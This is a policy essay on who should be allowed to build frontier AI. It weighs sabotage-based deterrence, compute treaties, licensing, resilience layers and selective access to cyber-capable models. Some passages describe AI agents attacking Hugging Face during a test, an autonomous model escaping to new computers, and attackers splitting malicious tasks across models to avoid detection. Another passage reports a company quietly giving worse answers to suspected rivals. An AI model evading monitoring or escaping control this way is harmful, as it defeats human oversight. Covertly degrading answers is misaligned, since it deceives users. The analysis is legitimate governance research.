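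"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the great powers can restrain each other. When one state approaches superintelligence, its rivals have to fear that it will succeed and dominate them, or lose control of the system. They may regard either outcome as a threat to their survival and sabotage the project first. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

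Suppose country A begins training a system that it hopes will make the country unbeatable. Country B's spies find out, and B warns A to stop. If A continues, B might secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to understand these steps in advance, so that a small act of sabotage doesn't start a war by mistake.

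Threats are less useful against terrorists, who may have no data centre to lose. The paper warns that AI able to hack or to work with viruses would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe, and it proposes controls on advanced chips to keep these abilities from them. Rival powers could cooperate on such controls even while threatening each other's AI projects. But chip controls do more to stop terrorists from training a powerful model than from running one someone else trained.

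Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while an AI project becomes more dangerous gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal in its current form doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish crossing it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAIM depends mainly on sabotage rather than retaliation. A country that retaliates already knows about the attack, but a saboteur has to discover the project before it succeeds.

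Shorter projects are harder to discover in time. If B's spies have a 10 per cent chance each month of uncovering A's project, they will miss a 12-month project 28 per cent of the time and a six-month project 53 per cent of the time. B could also mistake a harmless data centre for a secret project and sabotage it. If that happened often, A would have little reason to hold back, since B might attack it anyway.

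Escalation is the other obvious danger, because A might answer an attack on its data centre with an attack of its own. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that the tension comes from building superintelligence, which other states could consider an act of war, and would exist even without their strategy. They think stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence, partly by changing how states perceive the risk of going ahead. This is a good answer to people who blame the strategy for the hostility, but it doesn't show that A would back down. A proud or frightened government might hide the project instead.

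A country can also make its project harder to sabotage by spreading the training over many sites. One enormous data centre is an easy target, but if A divides the same training among a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each, B may not find them all, however threatened it feels, and destroying half would only slow the work. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works best while frontier training needs a few huge sites, as it does today.

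A treaty could fix some of these weaknesses. A country that trained a model above 10^24 FLOP would be breaking a rule it had agreed to, so its rivals would not have to guess its intentions. Inspectors would also give them better information than spies alone. In that sense each plan depends on the other, since Scher and colleagues ultimately rely on force and Hendrycks and colleagues lack an agreed red line.

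### Whether saboteurs need hunters

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack. The owners of a frontier data centre would defend it, probably with agents of their own. An attacking agent would have to break in, stay there and ruin the training while the defenders tried to remove it. Vermeer requires much the same abilities of hunter/killer AI.

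The strategy doesn't strictly depend on hunters, because governments can carry out sabotage without them. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But the country with the best hunters has an advantage, because quietly spoiling a training run is less likely to start a war than dropping a bomb. As defenders improve, attackers will want stronger agents to get past them.

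A government could ban hunters for everyone else while building its own to enforce the ban. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could also allow this, since it permits cyber operations. Such an agent would have the same dangers as Warden, and rivals would find it just as hard to tell what it was for.

Scher and colleagues mention an alternative that would not require a break-in. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either country shut the other's down permanently. Neither country would need a hunter to use the switches, but every switch would be an attractive target for hackers. Accepting one would also take a great deal of trust or fear.

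### How governments could lose the option

Governments that reject a ban today might consider one necessary in five years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether they could still impose one then. Barnett helped draft the MIRI treaty, and his paper, published in August, assumes similar rules. He lists 15 ways such rules could become much more costly or stop working, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

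| Route | How it weakens limits | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread | Inspectors can't find enough of them | Difficult |
| Chip-making spreads | There are too many factories to watch | Difficult |
| Owners defeat the monitoring | Inspectors can't tell what chips are doing | Possible |
| Distributed training | Small clusters combine for a large run | Difficult |
| More efficient training | Dangerous models fit under the threshold | Almost impossible |
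| New kinds of AI, or longer running time | Training compute no longer indicates ability | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Better methods keep appearing | Difficult |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | No one can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases that model | People run it on small clusters | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous autonomous model escapes | It finds new computers for itself | Almost impossible |
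| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters oppose restraint | Difficult |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against restraint | Possible |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals won't stop either | Possible |
| No one enforces the rules | Cheats expect no punishment | Possible |
| World politics changes | The United States and China can't lead a deal | Difficult |

AI hardware is still fairly easy to control because most computing power sits in a small number of large data centres. But if there were 10 million AI chips in the world and inspectors found 99 per cent, the missing 100,000 would be enough to train a frontier model, provided somebody could gather and power them. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave no proper sales records. Barnett also thinks some governments might stockpile chips before a ban or keep inspectors out of military sites. He is less worried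 about secret chip factories, since new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature.

Distributed training would make scattered chips more useful. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let separate clusters work more independently and exchange results less often. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on doing this efficiently. This research is evidence of progress, but it falls well short of showing that someone could secretly train a dangerous model on hundreds of permitted clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, allowing fewer chips in each, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each step would intrude on more people who had done nothing wrong.

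The difficulty of enforcing a ban increases most when somebody trains a dangerous model. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster, but the finished model can run on a few processors. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, so a company couldn't prove to a suspicious rival that it had deleted its model. A government that waited until then to act would have to monitor small clusters all over the world.

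Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" models broadly, to include those that could cause a catastrophe themselves, those that could substantially help build one that would, and those that someone could modify to do either. In August, he assumed that existing systems were not yet in this category. AISI's later results with GPT-6.2 Astra don't settle whether they are, because there is no agreed test.

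Some of the political routes are easier to reverse. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties. Other routes could get worse as AI improves. Companies with more money can lobby harder, and Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-written news site to discredit its critics. A war between the United States and China would rule out mutual inspections for years.

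The routes also reinforce one another. For example, an undiscovered cluster of 1,000 chips matters little until the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls from 100,000 to 1,000. Barnett gives no probability for any of the routes, so a government can't use the list to estimate how long limits will hold.

### How a fixed threshold loses its force

Researchers can estimate only roughly how fast the compute needed for training falls. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement, so a developer can reach the same ability with a third of the compute after 12 months. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If *r* is the yearly improvement, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years.

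Suppose that models trained with today's methods become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, and that a treaty bans every run above 10^24. The largest permitted run then uses a hundredth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If training becomes *r* times as efficient each year, a permitted run could produce a dangerous model after ln 100 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 run |
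|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 25 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The 1.2-fold rate is a hypothetical figure for what might happen if limits on research worked well. The compute threshold would then last for a generation. Without such limits, it would last between one and four years, according to the estimates Barnett cites.

Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may own without supervision. At a threefold improvement each year, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

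Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. But past rates come from a period when thousands of researchers worked freely and published much of what they found. A ban on that work should slow progress, though nobody knows by how much.

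The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 is probably already out of date, because its drafters based it on the methods of August 2025. Sixteen months later, a run of that size would match one of about 4 × 10^24 under the old methods if efficiency had improved threefold a year, or about 2 × 10^26 if it had improved sixtyfold a year. The limit would still do roughly what its drafters intended at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it would allow models stronger than almost anything that existed when they wrote it.

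### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they trail the best models by about four months, and AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If AISI's gap applied to the Zero Energy range, which GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over by 1 December, a model that could do the same would become available to download between April and July 2027.

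That date could easily be wrong. A lag measured across many tests may not hold for the hardest one, and a developer could decide not to publish a model that did well on it. Open-weight developers also learn from frontier developers, so they might slow down if frontier development stopped.

The short lag is a problem for licensing. A government that let five companies build hunters and refused everyone else might preserve those companies' lead for only a few months, unless it could also stop developers in other countries from publishing comparable models. A worldwide halt would avoid that problem if it began before anyone had trained the dangerous model. If it began later, governments would have to try to contain files that were already on thousands of computers.

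Barnett thinks governments should act early because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. But this advice would have sounded just as sensible in 2020, and it includes no way to tell when a government has waited too long. His practical proposals are easier to defend because they have smaller downsides than a halt. New AI chips could be designed to work only if they securely report their location, small customers could rent computing power in large data centres instead of buying chips, and exporting countries could keep chip-making machines out of places that would probably refuse inspections.

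## Openness, resilience and selective access

If a lead in AI lasts only a few months, a government may gain little by deciding who is allowed to build the strongest systems. Critics of restriction expect any barrier to fail quickly. They think the effort would do more good making hospitals, power grids and ordinary software harder to attack.

### The feasibility objection

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licences when GPT-4 was still the state of the art, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They point out that a criminal can train a model without a licence. To catch him, the regulator would have to make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power, and it would have to watch smaller and smaller customers as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019,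 training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. The estimates that Barnett cites for recent models start at three times cheaper each year, so this part of the objection has grown stronger.

Their other example was Falcon, a leading open model of the time, whose developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they listed, from $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, this would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They estimated less than $1 million because large customers get discounts. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

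Some critics of licensing think it could make AI less safe. If thousands of apps rely on one company's model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them. They would rather have many universities, companies and non-profits build and test advanced models in the open.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and that hostile states can match frontier models within months. To keep dangerous AI from spreading, it argues, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. The government would then face the same demand for restrictions with the next dual-use technology.

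Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June was extraordinary on all three counts, while California's SB 53 is much milder. They don't reject every limit, since they regard export controls on chips as modest and accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

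Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, and their main evidence comes from computer security. Fuzzers, which search for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed people at this for years. Anyone can download one, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than intruders do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites on the early internet, before defences improved, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

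A licensing law can still be useful if criminals ignore it. OpenAI and AISI, whose tests led to the two incidents in July, would almost certainly have obeyed one. The feasibility objection is therefore much stronger against licences meant to prevent misuse than against licences meant to prevent accidents at the largest companies.

The short lag is also a problem for resilience, the remedy that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer. In their first essay they expected restriction to work for a few years, and in their second they expect a few months. If the second estimate is right, schools and hospitals have only those months to improve their defences, unless someone slows the spread of dangerous models. They concede that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience, because it needs new laws, money and many agencies working together.

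### Fixed dangers and a moving frontier

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with her opponents that AI may make it much easier to attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, that some people will try, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she denies that governments can solve the problem by indefinitely keeping such AI from spreading.

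Toner separates two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever the best current systems can do, and reaching it takes more computing power every year. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, and it gets cheaper to reach every year once someone has achieved it. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

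A hunter like Warden involves both kinds. To be useful, it must keep up with the frontier, because it has to beat the strongest rogue AI of the day. An old hunter that can no longer do this could still do the city council a lot of harm just by breaking into its payroll system, which may not change for years.

Toner calls the time between the first appearance of an ability and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know roughly what is coming and can prepare. Suppose a water company needs ten months to replace its control software and the buffer lasts five. The company is exposed for five months. If forecasters warn it three months before the ability appears, and developers delay open release by two months, it finishes just in time. Toner supports both measures, and she favors restrictions that give defenders time to do a specific piece of work.

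She acknowledges that this plan has limits. If AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once, she doubts society would cope. Somebody might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument also doesn't cover loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

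A supporter of licences for frontier developers could therefore accept nearly everything Toner says. She thinks chip controls can't stop someone with eight processors in a basement, but could realistically limit how many groups can build the clusters needed for frontier training. She also suspects that many people who cite terrorism to justify restrictions worry at least as much about AI takeover, but think terrorism sounds more respectable. If she is right, they are relying on the weaker argument for restrictions.

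### Surveillance and foreign rivals

In a TIME article that appears in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer, of a free-market think tank, objects that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" surveillance. He also objects that other countries, above all China, might not follow the same rules.

Licensing requires more surveillance as the computing threshold falls. A regulator can monitor Colossus 2 without searching homes or reading private messages, but finding every cluster of 16 chips would be far more intrusive. Thierer's objection is therefore weak against a rule for today's largest data centres and gets stronger as dangerous training moves to smaller ones. Legislators could partly answer it by giving the law an expiry date or by requiring a new vote before the regulator may inspect sites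 below a certain size.

Recent evidence supports his doubts about China. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking skills. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the flaws. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to attack.

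Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but an American licence would not have kept it off the internet. The licence would still have reduced the danger from American laboratories, which matters if the worry is an escaped agent. Rival governments may also cooperate on narrower aims. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* introduces essays by American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks between the two countries. The essays discuss whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by groups such as terrorists. Both countries would be targets, so their governments have a reason to try, but the essays don't report any cooperation so far.

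### Four layers of resilience

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the more developers there are, the harder it is to control what they build. They recommend that governments also work to reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divide the work of countering hostile agents into four layers. The last column of the table applies these layers to the dispute over who may build advanced AI.

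| Layer | Aim | Example | Does it require limits on builders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous tools | Giving a new model only to vetted defenders | Yes, or at least limits on release |
| Defend | Make targets harder to attack | Finding and patching flaws | No |
| Detect | Notice hostile agents at work | Decoy computers that attract them | No |
| Disrupt | Weaken or stop hostile agents | Cutting off the servers they run on | No, unless the method is a hunter |

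Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to put detection first, because nobody can expel an agent or shut down its servers without noticing it. Detection also makes failed attempts risky for the intruder. Suppose an intruder must pass five stages, and each attempt at a stage has a 20 per cent chance of success. If nobody is watching, it can keep trying until it passes all five. If each failure carries a 10 per cent chance that defenders spot the intruder and remove it permanently, its chance of finishing falls to about 19 per cent. At 20 per cent per failure, it falls to about 5 per cent. Even modest detection can therefore help, although these figures overstate the defender's chances because real intruders may learn from their failures or come back.

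Agents could be harder to spot than human hackers, who tend to reuse the same methods. In 2025 Google found malware that used a language model to rewrite its own code every hour. An attacker can also divide the work among several companies' models so that no company sees enough to be suspicious. In one experiment, researchers who split malicious programming tasks between two models succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they used either model alone.

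One of the best-known successes in detecting AI misuse relied on a single company seeing all of the activity. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude Code agent to target about 30 organisations. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others could pool their warnings. They would also give legitimate agents a digital identity that operators of critical infrastructure can check. A hostile agent wouldn't carry an honest identity, but it might be easier to spot once most other agents did.

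In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found, somewhat reassuringly, that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. It made this assessment before seeing the Astra models take over Zero Energy.

All of this is expensive, and the organisations that need it most are often the least able to pay. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a selfish reason to spend the money. He expects damaging AI accidents to become common, so that a country's success will depend on the benefits left after it has paid for the damage. To illustrate with invented numbers, one country might gain 100 units a year from advanced AI and lose 60 to accidents and attacks. A second might start two years later and gain only 90 a year, but lose 20. The second country's total would overtake the first's less than five years after the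 first began. Jackson's argument assumes that the first country doesn't use its lead to shut the second one out.

### Disruption without hunters

Three of the four layers can work without agents that attack other agents, but the fourth, disruption, may require them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues define disruption as imposing costs on hostile agents, degrading them and finally neutralising them, which could describe Vermeer's hunter/killer AI.

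Whoever already controls the machines can do much of this, for example by closing a spy's account or switching off a rented server. Defenders can also build honeypots, the decoy systems in the table, to lure an agent onto a computer the defenders own. The agent reveals its methods there, so defenders can study it without breaking into other systems.

Janes, a defence publication, describes a DARPA programme to build "autonomous software agents" that counter malicious programs planted in large networks of hijacked computers. These programs are much simpler opponents than a rogue AI, but the idea of using autonomous systems for defence is similar. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supports research on autonomous defence, but its paper *Autonomous Cyber Defense* lists as an open question whether anyone can develop defensive agents without also developing offensive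 ones.

A country could adopt the first three layers, and the lawful parts of the fourth, without settling that question. The question would come up again if the host of a rogue AI couldn't or wouldn't shut it down, but it would be less urgent, because an AI that can't find many weak targets does less damage while the authorities look for a slower way to stop it.

### Hugging Face's Chinese model

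When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it found that rules against misuse can obstruct defenders. Its staff first sent the attack records, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

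The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that this drew even more attention than the attack. The model helped staff reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Because the model ran on the company's own computers, none of those credentials left the company.

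By May, Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program that lifted some safeguards for security professionals. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes Diana Kelley, Noma Security's head of security, as saying that no frontier developer offered incident responders a verified way round the safeguards, which was a slight overstatement. But PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, not the newer Fable 5, and security teams still reported refusals on models with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic also logged Fable 5 conversations and had people review some of them, which many companies could not accept for records full of customers' details. Because the programme vets applicants, it is of limited use to someone who first hears of it during a break-in.

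The case shows that restrictions can hinder defenders. The obstacle was a rule about use, applied according to the content of a request with too little regard for who was asking. Requiring a licence to build models would not have caused this problem. But a ban on publishing strong models might have removed the alternative, and Hugging Face would then have had to read 17,000 records by slower means. An attacker can always choose a model without safeguards, as OpenAI's testers had done for their own reasons.

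One case can't show how often this happens or whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. A criminal can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Weighing the two effects would require counting the defenders whom safeguards obstruct and the attackers whom they stop, and those attackers have no reason to come forward. It is also unclear how long the refusals delayed Hugging Face. As a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face is better equipped than most victims. A small hospital would probably have neither the chips nor the staff to run such a model.

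Milner and Weinberger, who work for the security company Echo, agree in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have* that the case "did not prove that open systems are inherently better". They want safeguards that consider who is asking and which systems that person is entitled to examine. Hugging Face said that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run in-house. Any organisation can do this if it can afford the hardware and somebody still publishes good weights.

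### Who gets the strongest models

Selective access combines two of the four layers, delay and defence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues put Anthropic's Project Glasswing in both. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* calls selective access "differential access".

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. It withheld the model from the public because, in its view, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. At a bank, the model helped stop a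 fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. Its figures for serious flaws by 22 May show how the work slowed at each stage.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They found it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
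| Anthropic had told the software's maintainers, in some cases before a full check | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

These are early figures, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But several maintainers, many of them volunteers, said they lacked capacity, and some asked the company to send its reports more slowly. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds, of which 97 (about 6 per cent) had been repaired.

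Companies made repairs faster when they were fixing their own code. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Much of the world's software therefore had too few people to check and install repairs, and access to the most powerful model did little to relieve that shortage.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most, this meant that an attack might affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria make sense for a scarce and dangerous tool, but a small hospital with poor security fails both. It benefits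 only if its software suppliers are admitted and it installs their patches. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need such tools, but the two rounds admitted about 200.

OpenAI's programme is open to individuals as well as organisations, and the company examines applicants more closely. Its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a system based on identity and trust, in which vetted defenders meet fewer refusals. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which answers more security questions, under stricter checks and monitoring. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on extra account protection. This rule is sensible because anyone who steals an account also gains its access. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, and covers only authorised defensive work.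 OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen security for others.

A developer can also run the agent in-house and give away the results. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, attackers already knew about the flaw, but it was fixed before they could use it. This approach avoids having to decide whom to trust with the agent, but outsiders depend on Google to choose which software it examines.

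Selective access works only while everyone with a comparable model holds back. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and said that some might release their models without safeguards. On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. A law could require all developers at that level to give vetted defenders access first, which would stop one company from undermining the others' restraint, at least within the country that passed it. At present, each company sets its own criteria for access and can refuse a hospital without giving it any right of appeal.

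### Access that another state can withdraw

Defenders who use a foreign company's AI models depend on that company's government as well as the company. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June, allied governments and businesses lost access without warning. On 26 June the American government restored certain trusted partners' access to the more specialised model, Mythos 5, and other countries regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defence and that the developer's home state can revoke it within days. The French president similarly warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

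Selective access to AI has been compared with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis after that. Europe, a close ally, built its own system, Galileo, because it could not be sure the signal would always be available. Russia and China also have their own systems.

Few countries could do the same with AI. The cost of training a frontier model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that could just afford a leading model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, train their own experts and run open-weight models in their own data centres.

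The last of these is the quickest, but it mostly replaces dependence on the United States with dependence on China, whose companies now lead in open-weight models. The Chinese government could stop them from publishing new ones. A country would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind newer models each month. An American law against publishing the weights of strong models would make the problem worse for America's allies by removing a source they might trust more.

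The exposure is limited for now because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Governments can fix these without a frontier model or anyone's permission.

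## How limiting builders concentrates power, and what could check it

The June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's American customers along with its foreign ones, so people in the country that builds the strongest models also depend on whoever controls access to them. Limiting who may build such models increases this dependence, because anyone who loses access to one model has fewer alternatives.

Suppose a government licenses only five companies to build agents like Warden. The five hold the complete systems, including the versions without safeguards that they use for testing. A newspaper gets a restricted version of Warden that guards the newspaper's own network, refuses many requests and stops working if the company closes the account. The newspaper might buy a competitor's agent to protect itself from Warden, but Warden is built to defeat other agents. If it does so reliably, the newspaper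 has only the law to protect it, and whoever controls Warden has power over the newspaper. The officials who grant the licences also have some of that power, because the company could lose its business by displeasing them.

The story could turn out differently if open-weight or foreign models keep up with the licensed ones, if the restricted version is good enough for defence, or if Warden loses its fights. Fights between capable agents remain almost untested, so it is a prediction that one company's agent could defeat the others. But the earlier parts of the story need no new technology. Five companies already own or use the largest data centres, and Project Glasswing admitted only about 200 organisations.

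### Full and restricted access

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Its main objection to licences is the gap between using a model through a service and having the model itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. He concluded that a regulator that insists on safe models will let the public use them only through a narrow service, much as ChatGPT let people talk to GPT-4 without giving them the model.

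People inside the company can do much more. They can retrain the model for a new purpose, study and change its weights, and use it to help build the next one. Howard expected this last advantage to grow with each generation. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's work gives his prediction some support, but open-weight models trailed the best ones by only about four months in 2026.

Howard also predicted that some people without full access would steal the weights, and that some would spend the roughly $100 million he thought it would cost to build their own model. Others would try to get senior jobs at the companies or join the government departments that make the decisions. Better security can stop a thief, but not someone whom a company's board appoints as chief executive or the president puts in charge of licences. Howard thought that a licensing board could become "potentially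 the most powerful group in the world".

Howard's $100 million figure is out of date. Konwinski's 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Fewer organisations can afford to build one than Howard supposed, which makes his worry about concentration more serious.

The attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test and mostly with a model that OpenAI had not released, is evidence against another of his claims. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does harm only when somebody uses it, and he wanted governments to regulate uses instead of development.

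Howard's alternative was to publish strong models so that everyone had full access. Everyone could then use a model in the same ways, but some would still have more computing power than others. If one copy of Warden needs eight processors, a hospital with eight can run one copy and a company with 100,000 can run 12,500. Publishing Warden would also help both the hospital and criminals inspect it and find its weaknesses.

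Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, gives an example of how restricted access can work against competitors. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed its product to give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival AI systems. It reversed the policy after researchers objected that those users weren't being told. Konwinski thinks the mistake was to assume that the decision was Anthropic's to make. Few people would mind if a bakery refused to supply a rival bakery, but the case is different if every university and hospital needs the product and only a handful of companies can make it.

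### Market power and the charge of capture

Market power is the ability to charge more or offer less without losing customers to a competitor, while political power is the ability to make people obey. A company with enough market power may gain some political power, but the two need different remedies. A competition authority can fine a company or break it up, but neither measure would do much about a president who commands the only effective hunter.

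The cost of holding a licence can by itself increase large companies' market power. If a licence holder must spend $20 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Most current proposals exempt small companies, but this only postpones the cost until they grow.

Capping the number of licences would concentrate power more than granting one to anyone who meets published conditions. New York capped the number of taxi medallions, the permits to run a cab, and their owners came to profit from keeping the number low. With published conditions, a new company can at least see what it has to do. Someone who wants few builders for the sake of safety may still prefer a cap, so the aims of safety and of limiting concentrated power conflict here.

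*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, June 2026) adds that a few licensed companies would decide who may use the strongest models and on what terms. Those companies can also start competing with the businesses that build on their models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on 30 November after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped up the work. One day's share prices are a better measure of investors' fears than of market power, but the fear is understandable because a developer can use its best model to enter its customers' business before selling it to them.

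Regulatory capture happens when a powerful company shapes the rules, or wins over the officials who enforce them, so that regulation protects it from competition. The company may sincerely believe in the danger, just as a locksmith may sincerely believe that amateurs ruin locks and also benefit from a law against them.

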